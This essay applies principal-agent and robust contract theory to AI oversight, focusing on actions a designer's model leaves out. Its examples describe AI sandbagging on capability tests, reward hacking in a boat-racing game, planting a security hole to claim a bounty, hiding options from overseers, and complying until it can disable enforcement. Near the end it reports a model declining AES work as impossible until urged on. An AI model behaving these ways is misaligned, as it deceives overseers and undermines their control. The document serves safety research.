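# Principal-agent models of AI oversight and actions the model leaves out

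## Principal-agent games, AI oversight and unmodelled actions

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, who may have different aims and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. Examples include shareholders relying on managers and patients relying on doctors. Economists have modelled such relationships since the 1970s, mostly to design mechanisms, which are rules the principal commits to in advance to give the agent an incentive to do what the principal wants. Since at least 2018, some AI safety researchers have used the same models with a human or a developer as the principal and an AI system as the agent.

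Principal-agent models are attractive because a designer can use them to prove how badly things could turn out under a given set of rules. A designer who knows what the AI can do and what it wants can work out how it will respond to those rules, without understanding what goes on inside the system. But the proof covers only the actions the designer included in the model, and a capable AI may have others.

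### A small example

*An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) sets out the standard model, which a case with two actions can illustrate. Suppose the agent can work, which produces output worth 100 to the principal and costs the agent 4, or idle, which produces nothing and costs nothing. These two actions form the modelled action set. Output can in principle lie anywhere from 0 to 200, which matters once the designer allows that the agent may have other actions.

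The principal observes the output but not the action, a situation economists call hidden action. A contract can therefore tie payments only to output. The principal's payoff is the output minus the payment, and the agent's payoff is the payment minus the cost of its action. The principal announces the contract, and the agent then picks the action that gives it the highest payoff, called its best response.

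Under a flat wage of 10, the agent gets 10 for idling and 6 for working, so it idles and the principal loses 10. If the contract instead pays a bonus *w* when output reaches 100 and nothing otherwise, working gives the agent *w* − 4 and idling gives it 0. The agent therefore works only if *w* − 4 ≥ 0. This inequality is the incentive constraint, and the smallest bonus that satisfies it is 4.

| Action | Output | Cost to the agent | Agent's payoff with a bonus of 4 | Principal's payoff |
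|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 100 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the bonus is exactly 4, the agent is indifferent. The usual convention is to assume that it then does what the principal prefers, because a slightly larger bonus would make it do so anyway.

The example also assumes limited liability: the payment can never fall below a fixed minimum, here zero. The assumption matters because, without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent, provided the agent is rich enough and does not mind risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe this solution in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. In the example, the agent would pay 96 up front and keep whatever it produced. The principal would then have 96 whatever the agent did next, including things nobody had listed, so long as the agent could damage nothing beyond the project. An agent with no wealth cannot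 buy the project, so the risk of bad output stays with the principal.

A guarantee is the lowest expected payoff the principal can get over all the cases the designer considers possible. With the two actions above and a bonus of 4, there is only one case, and the guarantee is 96. But if work really costs the agent 4.1, the agent idles and the principal gets nothing. Dütting and colleagues count this reliance on perfect knowledge of costs and probabilities among the main drawbacks of optimal contracts.

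Hidden action does no harm in this example. A principal who sees output of 100 can infer that the agent worked, because no other action on the list produces 100. That inference may be wrong if the list omits another action that does. In richer models, each action can lead to several outcomes with different probabilities, so output is weak evidence of what the agent did even when the list is complete.

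### AI oversight as a principal-agent game

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, put AI oversight in this form. In their model the AI has a type, which consists of the actions it can take, its preferences, and what it believes and can find out about the world. The designer does not know the type. The game then runs in a fixed order:

1. The AI learns its type and makes a report to the mechanism.
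2. The mechanism recommends a course of action and sets a schedule of rewards.
3. The AI privately learns something about the situation and acts.
4. The AI receives its own value for the result plus the reward, while the human's payoff depends only on the action and the situation.

Rewards take the place of wages here, with two differences. In the example above, the principal gives up 4 out of 100, whereas a developer can raise the reward in a training run without giving up anything. The AI's payoff also has a part that the designer did not set. An AI may gain something from an action apart from any reward, just as an employee who enjoys using the company car gets a private benefit from the job.

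Permissions are a special case of rewards. An allowed action carries a reward of zero and a forbidden one carries a reward of minus infinity, so no AI would choose it. Spending limits and restrictions on software tools can be modelled this way. The notation leaves out the practical means of stopping the AI, such as a missing password or an isolated computing environment, and the designer's need to recognise an action in order to forbid it. Bergemann and colleagues make the more general point that a reward can depend only on what an evaluator can identify about the action and the circumstances.

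Bergemann and colleagues count test results as reports in the game, along with such things as requests for approval and an AI's record during a trial period. Several AI companies have published policies under which the results of capability tests decide how, or whether, they deploy a model. Such a policy is a mechanism in the economists' sense, and a strategic AI can in effect choose its own permissions through its score. It can only understate its abilities, though, because it cannot pass a test that is beyond them. Deliberate underperformance of this kind is known as sandbagging. Bergemann and colleagues cite experiments in which models did worse on a test after learning that a high score would lead to restrictions or to the removal of the skill.

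Bergemann and colleagues argue that a principal-agent model needs only coherent behaviour from an AI, whether or not the AI has payoffs. If a system's choices are stable and consistent, an analyst can describe them as if the system were maximising something, whatever is going on inside it. The evidence that current systems are this consistent is mixed. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which language models chose much as textbook economic agents would, and other work that disputes whether their preferences are stable. They add that even when an AI is clearly optimising, nobody can be sure what it is optimising. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the AI's policy can act on it, so designers should measure the AI's response instead of assuming it. This seems right, and it means that an incentive constraint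 such as *w* − 4 ≥ 0 is partly an empirical claim about a particular system.

### Two readings of "contract"

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, say that a contract with a language model is ill-defined. They suggest treating the model's public release as the moment the contract is made. This separates what an AI conceals before release from what it does afterwards, but leaves open what the contract consists of. Two answers are in use, and enforcement means something different in each.

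On one reading, the contract is a motive that training instils. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare the reward function, the rule that scores an AI's behaviour during training, with a contract that states what an agent will receive for every action in every circumstance. Between people, such a contract is enforced by courts, or by neighbours and trading partners who shun anyone who breaks it. For an AI, training enforces the contract by reinforcing behaviour that scores well, which produces a disposition. Enforcement succeeds when that disposition matches the reward. A reward that engineers cannot get a system to learn with known techniques is like a clause that no court could apply. When enforcement fails in this sense, there is no breach, because the AI's motive differs from the reward the designer wrote. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) applies this reading to a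 working method, treating the reward model as the contract and the language model as the agent that responds to it.

On the other reading, the contract is a promise of payment to an AI that already has aims of its own. The main proposal of this kind is Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*. A developer would offer a possibly misaligned AI compensation, such as a donation to a foundation that furthers the AI's interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, report security holes or stop sabotaging safety research. Enforcement here means that each side can count on the other to deliver. An AI is not a legal person and cannot sue a developer who fails to pay, so Redwood Research suggests that trustees could hold the money and contract on the AI's behalf. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) notes that the law also does not generally hold an AI itself answerable for a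 breach, although the people or companies behind it may be liable. It proposes a technical remedy in which the AI must prove, before each payment it makes, that the payment and any fees keep it within its agreed budget.

A promise does not require a very sophisticated AI. *a taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned ais* requires only that the AI behave better when humans offer the deal than when they do not, and that it be sensitive to whether they follow through.

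The choice of reading affects which theorems carry over. Limited liability fits fairly well when the payment is read as a promise, because an AI that owns nothing can lose little beyond the payment on offer. (Hadfield and Koh point out that for AI agents to be held liable in court themselves, they would need assets in their own name that the court could seize.) It fits much less well when the payment is read as a motive, because a training reward is a number with no natural floor, and Bergemann and colleagues let it fall to minus infinity. Anyone who applies a result from contract theory should check whether its proof uses limited liability and, if so, what that condition represents in their system.

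### Three kinds of unmodelled action

An unmodelled action is one the agent can take but the model leaves out or gets wrong. This can happen in three ways, which need different remedies.

The designer may have listed the action but judged the AI incapable of it. For example, the designers of an AI agent that maintains a company's software may know that an agent could in theory break out of its isolated environment, but set the possibility aside because the model failed at it in testing. The model may have been sandbagging, or may have gained the ability later from new tools. Better capability tests would help. The framework of Bergemann and colleagues covers this case, since it assumes that the designer knows every action any AI might take and is unsure only which ones this AI can carry out.

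A model may also omit an action because nobody thought of it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a boat-racing video game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets, and it never finished the race. Capability tests do little to catch such omissions, because someone must first think of what to test. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard these gaps as routine and largely unavoidable, because people cannot imagine every contingency and, past some point, trying further is not worthwhile.

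The designer may also have listed the action, known that the AI could take it, and misjudged its effects. For example, the software agent may have permission to delete old log files. The designer listed this action as harmless, but an auditor needs those files to reconstruct what the agent did last month.

Whether an action counts as unforeseen or misjudged depends on how finely the designer describes actions. Bergemann and colleagues allow a single "action" to be an entire sequence of steps. Under that description, the boat's circling was already on the list as one of the possible sequences of steering commands, but nobody had worked out its score. A complete list of actions can therefore be useless because no one has looked at most of its entries.

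Misjudged actions also cause a particular problem for the best-known approach that doesn't require a full list of actions. As Dütting and colleagues explain, the economist Gabriel Carroll proposed in 2015 that the principal should assume only that certain known actions are available, and allow the true action set to be any larger set that contains them. This covers actions that nobody imagined and actions wrongly thought infeasible, since both are additions to the known set. But if work in the example costs 6 rather than 4, the action "output 100 at cost 4" does not exist, and no larger set that includes it describes the real situation. Carroll's approach therefore requires the designer to be right about at least the actions on which the guarantee rests.

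### The question as the Alignment Project posed it

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a research fund called the Alignment Project. In August 2025, the institute published *Research Areas in Economic Theory and Game Theory*, which describes work the fund hoped to support. For a game between a human principal and an AI agent, the Alignment Project asks "how robust are proposed safety mechanisms to unknown actions in the AI's action space?" It asks this because AI systems may acquire capabilities that nobody anticipates, and it says alignment methods should still work when they do.

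The fund attached some narrower problems to the question. One starts from Carroll's finding that linear contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of output, are best when the action set is unknown. That finding assumes there is no sabotage. Another is to work out which of an AI's actions a contract can refer to, and how a principal should think about the rest.

The Alignment Project awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. The institute funded the work of Bergemann and colleagues through an Alignment Project grant. Their September 2026 draft still assumes a known and finite set of actions, and they name robustness to uncertainty about what AI agents can do, in Carroll's sense, as a direction for future research.

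## Test the guarantee by adding one action

The incentive constraints in a designer's proof compare the intended action with every other action on the list, so a list of *n* actions yields *n* − 1 inequalities. An action missing from the list has no inequality, so the AI may take it even if the proof is correct. In *Robust Incentives for Effort*, Carroll calls the assumption of a complete list unrealistic.

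The designer can find out how much depends on the list by adding to it deliberately:

1. Write down the incentive constraints and the AI's payoff from its best known action.
2. Add one action, giving its cost to the AI, the outcomes it can lead to and their probabilities.
3. Recompute the AI's best response. If the AI still prefers a known action, this addition does no harm.
4. If the AI switches, work out what the principal now gets. Then look for the addition that makes the AI switch and leaves the principal with the least.

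The search in step 4 takes less imagination than one might expect. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, describes an action only by its cost to the agent and the probability it gives to each level of output, and leaves out what the agent physically does. So a designer can ask what would happen if the AI had a free way to produce an output of exactly 10, without knowing of one. (If the mechanism rewards a measurement that can come apart from the real outcome, the added action needs a value for each.)

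Suppose a developer offers an AI 5 for reporting a security hole. Searching for one costs the AI 1, and closing it is worth 50 to the developer. In the model, the AI can search and report, which gives it 4, or do nothing, which gives it 0. The developer therefore expects a net gain of 45. Now add a third action, in which the AI plants a hole at a cost of 0.5 and reports it. This gives the AI 4.5, so it stops searching, and the developer pays 5 without gaining anything. The original constraint, 5 − 1 ≥ 0, still holds, but the model left out the constraint 5 − 1 ≥ 5 − 0.5, which fails.

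### Why the principal can lose when the agent gains

Under a given contract, an extra action can never lower the agent's best payoff, because the agent can ignore it. The principal may end up better or worse off, because the agent chooses which action to take. If the agent in the running example found a free way to produce 150, a bonus of 4.01 for reaching 100 would bring the principal about 146 instead of 96. But the agent takes a new action whenever the payment minus the cost exceeds its best known payoff, and output matters to the agent only through the payment. Unless the contract links the two payoffs, the principal is guaranteed only the lowest possible value of output minus payment.

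Carroll turns this into a formula. Let *V* be the agent's best payoff from the known actions, *y* the output, *w*(*y*) the payment for that output, and E the expected value. Apart from some boundary cases, the guarantee is

the minimum of E[*y* − *w*(*y*)] over all probability distributions of output with E[*w*(*y*)] ≥ *V*.

The cost of the added action does not appear because the most harmful addition has zero cost. A positive cost would only make the agent less willing to choose it. If output can take finitely many values, this is a linear program with two constraints. The probabilities must sum to one, and the expected payment must be at least *V*. Such a program always has a solution that uses at most two output levels, so the designer can find the worst case by checking pairs of levels.

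### Three contracts compared

In the running example, the agent can idle or produce 100 at a cost of 4, and output can be as high as 200. If the agent has only those two actions, each of the following contracts makes it work.

A small bonus pays the agent 4.01 if output reaches 100. Working then gives the agent 0.01 and the principal 95.99. If the agent can also take a free action that produces 100 with a probability of 0.3% and otherwise produces nothing, that action gives it about 0.012 on average. This is more than the 0.01 from working, so the agent stops working and the principal's expected payoff falls to 0.29. Lowering the bonus toward 4 makes the problem worse, because the agent would then stop working for a free action with an even smaller chance of success.

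A contract with a low threshold pays the agent 20 once output reaches 10. If the agent works, it gets 16 and the principal gets 80. But if the agent can also take a free action that produces exactly 10, taking it gives the agent 20, and the principal pays 20 for an output of 10.

A 20% share of output also gives the agent 16 and the principal 80 from work. The agent will abandon work only for an action that pays it at least 16. The principal always keeps four times what the agent receives, so the principal's expected payoff cannot fall below 64. A free action that produces 81 comes close to that limit.

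| Contract | Known actions only | Add: free, 100 with probability 0.3% | Add: free, exactly 10 | Add: free, exactly 81 | Lowest with any addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.01 if output reaches 100 | 95.99 | 0.29 | 95.99 | 95.99 | 0.24 |
| 20 once output reaches 10 | 80 | 80 | −10 | 61 | −10 |
| 20% of output | 80 | 80 | 80 | 64.80 | 64 |

*The principal's expected payoff under each contract.*

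The action that ruins the small-bonus contract and the one that ruins the low-threshold contract are each harmless under the other two contracts. The search for a harmful action therefore has to start from the contract being tested, and a fixed set of test actions is a poor substitute.

The designer also has to patch the bonus again each time the agent finds a new action that defeats it. A designer who learns of the 0.3% action can raise the bonus to 4.02 and get almost 96 again, but only until the agent finds a free action that succeeds 1% of the time. Carroll proves that for any set of actions, some contract tailored to that set gives the principal strictly more than the best linear contract can guarantee (in this example, more than 64). So a patch will always look better than the share if the designer tests it only against the action that prompted it.

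A bonus of 20 for reaching 100 also guarantees 64, so bonuses don't always fail. The agent gives up 16 by abandoning work, so it would switch to a free alternative only if that reached 100 at least 80% of the time, and the principal keeps 80 each time it does. The small bonus fails because the agent loses almost nothing by abandoning work. The large bonus's guarantee depends on work reliably producing 100. If work instead produced 50 or 150 with equal chances, the agent would collect the bonus half the time and gain only 6 from working. It would then switch to a free action that reached 100 just over 30% of the time, leaving the principal with about 24, whereas the share would still guarantee 64.

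Carroll concedes that it is unrealistic to let the agent produce large amounts of output for free, and he shows how to add a lower bound on costs. Suppose the designer knows that each unit of expected output costs the AI at least 0.02, half the rate for work. Under the share, the AI now abandons work only if the added action produces at least about 89, and the guarantee rises from 64 to about 71. The principal can still lose 10 under the low threshold and can still be left with less than 1 under the small bonus. Private benefits, by contrast, lower the guarantee. If the AI would privately gain 6 from the added action, it would take that action at an output just above 50, and the share would leave the principal with about 40.

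### Why one added action is enough

A capable AI may have thousands of actions that nobody listed, but in Carroll's model, adding one at a time is a sufficient test, because the worst case is the same whether the agent might have at most one extra action or any number of them.

When the agent chooses an action from a large set, deleting every other unlisted action doesn't change its choice, because its best option in the large set is still its best in the smaller one. The principal therefore gets the same payoff. This means that adding a single action can do as much harm as adding many.

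The added action must be allowed to differ greatly from the known ones. Carroll warns that his results may not hold if the designer considers only actions close to the known ones. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) therefore runs a weaker test if it tries only variations on familiar behaviour.

An action can be a sequence of steps, and if the AI works in many steps or takes a capability test before deployment, the added action has to be a complete plan. For example, the AI might underperform on the test, wait, and later use a skill the test was meant to find. Adding one step is not enough, because two steps that are harmless alone can cause harm together. An AI that copies a password can do little with it until it also finds a way to send it out. If several AIs act at once, the designer may need to add one plan for each.

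### Worst case, probabilities or regret

Economists would usually put probabilities on the unknown actions and maximise the expected payoff, instead of scoring a contract by its worst case. By that standard, if the 0.3% action were the only one that might be missing, the small bonus would beat the share as long as the probability of that action was below about one in six. The decision then depends on a probability that the designer has little means of estimating. Zhang and Zhou (2025) object to the usual approach because it requires beliefs about every source of uncertainty, when some of that uncertainty is impossible to quantify or too complex.

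Carroll's model does assign probabilities to the results of each action. He suggests that these results depend on physical events that may be fairly familiar, whereas whole sets of possible actions are too abstract to reason about using probabilities. For AI, this argument is strongest for actions that nobody has imagined. If the only doubt is whether the AI can carry out a listed action, a rough probability based on capability tests may be better than none.

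Another option is to minimise regret, the gap between what the principal gets and what a contract written with full knowledge would have brought in. *Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (2024) does this for an agent whose costs are unknown but whose list of actions is fixed. One could extend the idea to unlisted actions, but regret counts missed opportunities as well as harm. Suppose that under the 20% share the agent could also produce 200 at a cost of 24.10. It would still choose work, which gives it 16, over the new action, which gives it 15.90. The principal would receive 80, as expected, yet regret would be about 96, because a contract written for the new action would have brought in about 176.

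Adding one action is also no longer enough to find the worst case. If the agent also has a free way to produce 81, the principal's payoff drops to 64.80 while the missed 176 remains, so regret rises to about 111. Someone designing a safety mechanism is mainly worried about harm, so the worst-case payoff seems the better measure.

Sometimes, though, no contract guarantees the principal anything. *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* (Carroll, 2018), a survey of the field, describes a 1978 model by Hurwicz and Shapiro in which the agent might need so much pay for its effort that hardly any profit is possible. Hurwicz and Shapiro compared contracts by the fraction each one guarantees of what the principal could have earned with full knowledge. By that standard, the best contract pays the agent half the output.

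Critics often call the worst-case approach too pessimistic, because real decision-makers rarely prepare only for the most extreme possibility. Carroll replies that they also rarely hold a full set of probabilities and maximise expected payoff, so both approaches simplify. This is a good answer to an economist who wants to explain why people write the contracts they do. It helps less with choosing a mechanism, because the share brings in 80 instead of 96 if the list is complete. A designer who has good reason to trust the list, and who could absorb a failure, may be right to choose the option that brings in 96.

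The worst case varies only the actions available to the agent, which still pursues its own payoff and, in Carroll's model, breaks ties in the principal's favour. In practice, two mechanisms can have the same worst case even though one does better in other situations, a point Carroll's survey credits to the economist Tilman Börgers. It therefore makes sense to use the worst case to reject mechanisms, and then to compare the remaining ones on the actions that seem likely.

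### Other meanings of "robust"

Economists also call mechanisms robust when they withstand problems other than missing actions. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the list of actions fixed and lets the agent choose any listed action whose payoff is within δ of the best. It shows that, with payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the principal can always secure at least the ordinary optimum minus 2√δ plus δ, so small lapses by the agent cause limited losses. In the running example, raising the bonus from 4 to 5 keeps the agent working even if it might accept any payoff less than 1 below its best, and the principal still gets 95. If the agent might have an unlisted action, the same bonus guarantees the principal only 19.

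Beliefs are another source of confusion. Next to its question about unknown actions, the Alignment Project asks whether robust mechanism design could help relax the assumptions behind alignment proposals. It cites *Robust mechanism design*, a 2005 paper by Bergemann and Morris, who also wrote *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* with a third economist. In the 2005 paper, they argue that economists assume too much common knowledge, meaning facts that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. They are concerned with what the participants believe about one another.

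Carroll's survey gives an example of how such assumptions can fail. Two buyers bid for an object. Half the time they value it equally, and otherwise their values are unrelated. The seller charges the higher bidder the full bid and requires each buyer to take a side bet that pays 1 if the bids match and loses 1 if they differ. Buyers who know these odds expect to break even on the side bet if they bid honestly, but are certain to lose it if they bid below their true value. So both bid honestly, and the seller collects the full value of the object. But a buyer who thinks the chance of a match is 40% expects to lose 0.2 on the side bet and will not take part in the auction.

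Bergemann and Morris look for mechanisms that work whatever the participants believe about each other, including their beliefs about each other's beliefs. In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design* (2012), they describe the programme as making hidden assumptions about common knowledge explicit and then weakening them. The possible outcomes and their values to each participant stay fixed. *The Robustness of Robust Implementation* (2011) starts from the same kind of fixed environment.

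A mechanism can be robust to participants' beliefs about one another and still fail when one of them has an extra action. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so honest bidding is best whatever a bidder believes about the others. If two bidders value the object at 10 and 8, the seller receives 8 and the winner gains 2. But if the stronger bidder can pay the weaker one 1 to stay away, and there is no minimum price, the seller receives nothing, the stronger bidder gains 9, and the weaker one gains 1. Robustness to beliefs may be worth having when several AIs monitor one another, but it offers little for a single AI facing a principal who has committed to the rules, because the AI has no other participants to hold beliefs about.

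## Judge how likely the list of actions is to be incomplete

Adding actions to a model shows how much the principal would lose if the list were incomplete, but not how likely the list is to be incomplete. Economists have spent fifty years studying people who delegate to agents they cannot fully watch. In 2019 and 2020, several writers on AI risk argued over whether that research shows how to judge this likelihood.

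### Hanson's case for modest losses

The argument began with a forecast by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He feared that AI systems would pursue easily measured goals, such as company profits or few complaints about the police, at the expense of what people really want. He also feared that some systems would seek influence for its own sake, and that humans would eventually lose control.

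In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson replied that this forecast does not fit what economists know about delegation. Economists measure part of the cost of delegating by the agent's rent, which is what the agent earns beyond the least that would get it to do the job. (In the running example, the 16 that the agent gains under a 20% share is rent.) Hanson finds it plausible that rents and other losses grow roughly in step with the value of what people delegate. An AI that does twice as much might keep and waste twice as much, and its principal would still be better off. For Christiano to be right, the losses would have to outgrow the gains until people were worse off than before.

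Hanson knows of no finding in the economics literature that delegation gets harder when agents are smarter. Economists have found that it gets harder when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when results are noisier, when an agent is hard to replace, and when agents can coordinate. Most of their models assume perfectly rational agents, which Hanson calls infinitely smart, and still produce modest rents. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do worse with more capable advisers. He thinks anyone who believes AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

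The point about infinitely smart agents is weaker than it looks, because a smart agent in these models always picks the best action from the list but cannot add to the list. In the running example, even an infinitely smart agent can only work or idle, so the worst it can do is idle. Under the low-threshold contract, the principal's payoff fell from 80 to −10 because the agent gained an action, although it was no better at choosing.

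### Models that assume the danger away

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson made this objection in 2020, after searching the literature and consulting several economists. They found that nearly all principal-agent models assume the principal knows every action the agent can take. They contrast this with a scenario associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI meets its goal in a catastrophic way that its designers never anticipated. These models rule out that scenario by assumption, so the modest losses they predict are not evidence against it.

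Carlier and Davidson found other reasons for caution. They could find only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and results in this field often change when a modeller alters a detail. Measuring rents also misses much of what Christiano feared. An employee who buys a gun with an ordinary wage and shoots the employer has done harm without earning an unusual rent. When Carlier and Davidson asked Christiano, he said his forecast did not require unusually high rents, since AI systems could earn ordinary ones and use the influence later.

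This seems enough to show that we can't infer that AI will cause modest losses just because economists find modest losses, but it doesn't show that large losses are likely. Hanson also objected to how Carlier and Davidson first described his view. He said he had only placed the burden of argument on those who expect high rents, and had not called the literature strong evidence against them.

Carlier and Davidson doubted that models in which the principal is unaware of some actions would teach anyone much about AI accidents, for three reasons. First, they expected the conclusions to follow too directly from the assumptions. In one model they describe, an employer does not know that a worker can inflate short-run results in ways that harm the firm later. The worker does so, and the employer suffers. Second, people mainly disagree about whether designers will overlook a catastrophic action,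 which such a model has to assume one way or the other. If an AI scientist believes that a few simple terms in the objective will rule out harmful behaviour, nobody can use an agency model to check whether those terms cover everything. Third, any list of what a superintelligent system might do would be guesswork.

Hanson answered in the comments that real agency relations are full of unawareness. If models without it failed to explain a large part of what happens between real principals and agents, economists would have had a strong reason to add it. So either unawareness of AI actions differs in kind or scale from ordinary unawareness, or models of it would be a real contribution that somebody should make. He was unimpressed by the complaint that the conclusions are too direct, since the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful. Carlier and Davidson accepted that the Bostrom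 and Yudkowsky scenario needs unawareness on a very different scale from the human cases. They counted that departure from past experience against the scenario, but thought unawareness on that scale would follow fairly naturally from a sudden and very large gap in intelligence.

Hanson is right that a simple model can be useful. The added-action test is very simple, and it finds weaknesses that the original constraints hide. But a model can be useful even if the designer's list of actions is incomplete. On completeness, Carlier and Davidson have the stronger argument, because a model can't produce any result until it has a list.

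### Enforcement removes actions too

Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, responded to Hanson's example of an imaginary child monarch with historical cases. Richard III deposed the young Edward V of England, whom he was supposed to protect, and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old Athitayawong after 36 days. Armstrong argues that economists study delegation where institutions are strong enough to punish gross betrayal, and that their results do not apply where nobody can punish it.

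A commenter pointed out that stories like these are easy to collect. To show that a gap in ability makes betrayal more likely, we would need to know whether advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Armstrong's main point does not depend on the answer, though. If a model assumes that courts enforce the contract perfectly, its agent cannot refuse a penalty, seize the principal's assets or remove the principal from power. Assuming perfect enforcement is therefore another way of leaving actions off the list, and it is easy to miss because it usually appears among the background assumptions.

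Carlier and Davidson agreed that most models assume enforcement, but thought the problem less serious than Armstrong did. They argued that if people could not enforce contracts with AIs, people would soon notice and stop using the AIs. One of their readers called this plausible but debatable, which seems fair, because an AI that complies until it can resist gives people little to notice beforehand. A designer can address this by adding "disable the enforcement" to the list of actions and applying the same test to it as to the others.

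### A principal who has never heard of an option

Most economic models of unawareness assume that the agent is the unaware party, whereas the concern in AI oversight is that the principal doesn't know all the actions available to the agent. In *Incentives for Unaware Agents*, von Thadden and Zhao (2012) study an agent who may not know all of her own options. Auster (2013) models a fully aware principal who decides how much to tell the agent. In *Moral Hazard With Unawareness*, Zhao (2008) allows either party to be unaware. The closest match is *Optimal Delegation and Information Transmission under Limited Awareness* (Auster and Pavoni, 2023), where the agent knows about actions that the principal is unaware of.

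A small example shows how the model works. Suppose a company lets an AI agent rent a server for each job. Half the jobs are light and half are heavy, and only the AI can tell which is which. The company gives the AI no rewards and controls it only through a permission set, the list of servers it may rent. For a light job, both the AI and the company prefer the small server. For a heavy job, the AI prefers the large server, then the medium, then the small.

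| Job | Small server | Medium server | Large server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Heavy | 0 | 8 | 5 |

*The company's payoff from each server.*

A company that knows about all three servers permits the small and the medium, and gets 9 on average. It doesn't permit the large one because the AI would then rent it for every heavy job, which would lower the average to 7.5. If the company has never heard of the medium server, it averages 5 by permitting only the small one and 7.5 by also permitting the large one. It therefore permits the large one, so the AI can get the server it prefers for heavy jobs by not mentioning the medium one.

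In the Auster and Pavoni model, actions lie on a scale and the agent always prefers a somewhat higher one than the principal does. The agent decides which unknown actions to reveal, the principal chooses the permission set, and the agent then learns the circumstances and acts. Suppose the agent's ideal action is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the principal's ideal is always lower by *b*, and each side loses the square of the distance between the chosen action and its own ideal. A principal who knows every action permits everything up to a cap *c*. The best cap equals the principal's average ideal in the cases where the agent would like to go higher:

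*c* = (1 + *c*)/2 − *b*, which gives *c* = 1 − 2*b*.

If *b* is 0.2, the cap is 0.6. When the principal knows of no actions near the cap, the agent does best by hiding every action between about 0.43 and 0.77 and revealing the rest. The principal then permits every action up to 0.43 and also 0.77, which is no further from the cap than 0.43 is. (When the distances are exactly equal, the principal is indifferent, and the model breaks the tie in the agent's favor.) Compared with when the principal knows of every action, the agent's expected loss is about two thirds lower and the principal's is about a quarter higher.

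The agent gains by hiding moderate actions and revealing extreme ones, even though the model doesn't assume that the missing actions will be moderate. There is some evidence that human experts do the same. In related work, Auster and Pavoni surveyed about 1,400 Italian retail investors. Those who knew less about finance reported shorter menus of products, which they also perceived as more extreme.

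When a simple cap would be best under full awareness, as it is in this model, a principal who already knows the action at the cap loses nothing, because the agent then has no reason to hide anything. A designer looking for missing options should therefore start near the limit of what the AI may do and ask whether there is a milder alternative to the most extreme permitted action.

But the model leaves out the danger that Carlier and Davidson had in mind, because it assumes that the agent cannot take any action outside the permission set. A principal who overlooks an action therefore only misses a good option. Auster and Pavoni also consider a contract that lists only what the agent may not do. The agent then reveals nothing, because it is free to take every action the principal has overlooked. This result follows directly from the assumptions, as Carlier and Davidson predicted.

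Hiding an action also works only if the principal cannot describe it. *Unawareness and Contracts* (Zhao, 2010), a thesis, separates uncertainty, where people know that they don't know something, from unawareness, where they don't know even that. A company that suspected medium servers existed could permit them just in case, and the AI would gain nothing by staying silent. AI developers are often in between, fairly sure that their list is incomplete but unable to describe what is missing. One remedy is a clause that lets the agent propose new actions later, which raises the question of who should decide on them.

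### Actions that stopped being infeasible in 2026

If a model cannot show whether its list of actions is complete, the evidence has to come from what AI systems prove able to do. The events of 2026 are mainly evidence about actions that a designer listed but set aside as too hard for the AI. They are weaker evidence about actions that nobody imagined, because in each case people had already set the problem.

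One such event is the rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve every environment and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If a designer had ruled out an action in March because it needed this kind of reasoning, that reason would no longer have held about eight months later.

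The perfect score came from a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and the same model scored 70.3% on the standard set-up. So what an AI can do depends partly on the software around it. A finding that an action is infeasible applies only to a particular model with a particular set of tools, and a designer should reconsider it when either changes. A high score on a reasoning test doesn't show that a model can carry out any particular harmful action, but it does show how quickly a low score can stop being a reason to leave such an action off the list.

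Another common reason for calling an attack infeasible is that experts have failed to find one. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers. It had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found a much better attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and gave it little help beyond project management advice.

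Earlier work had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain symmetry in HAWK's mathematics could use it to attack the scheme, but left open whether anyone could do so. A careful list of threats could therefore have included this attack, though a reasonable designer might still have crossed it off.

The AI system misjudged feasibility too. Two copies of the model worked on the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. In a separate project on AES, a widely used cipher, the model at first would not work on the problem because it considered any improvement impossible. After a researcher urged it on several times, it found an attack on a weakened version of AES that was 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. A model's statement that it cannot do something is therefore poor evidence that it can't, even when the statement is sincere.

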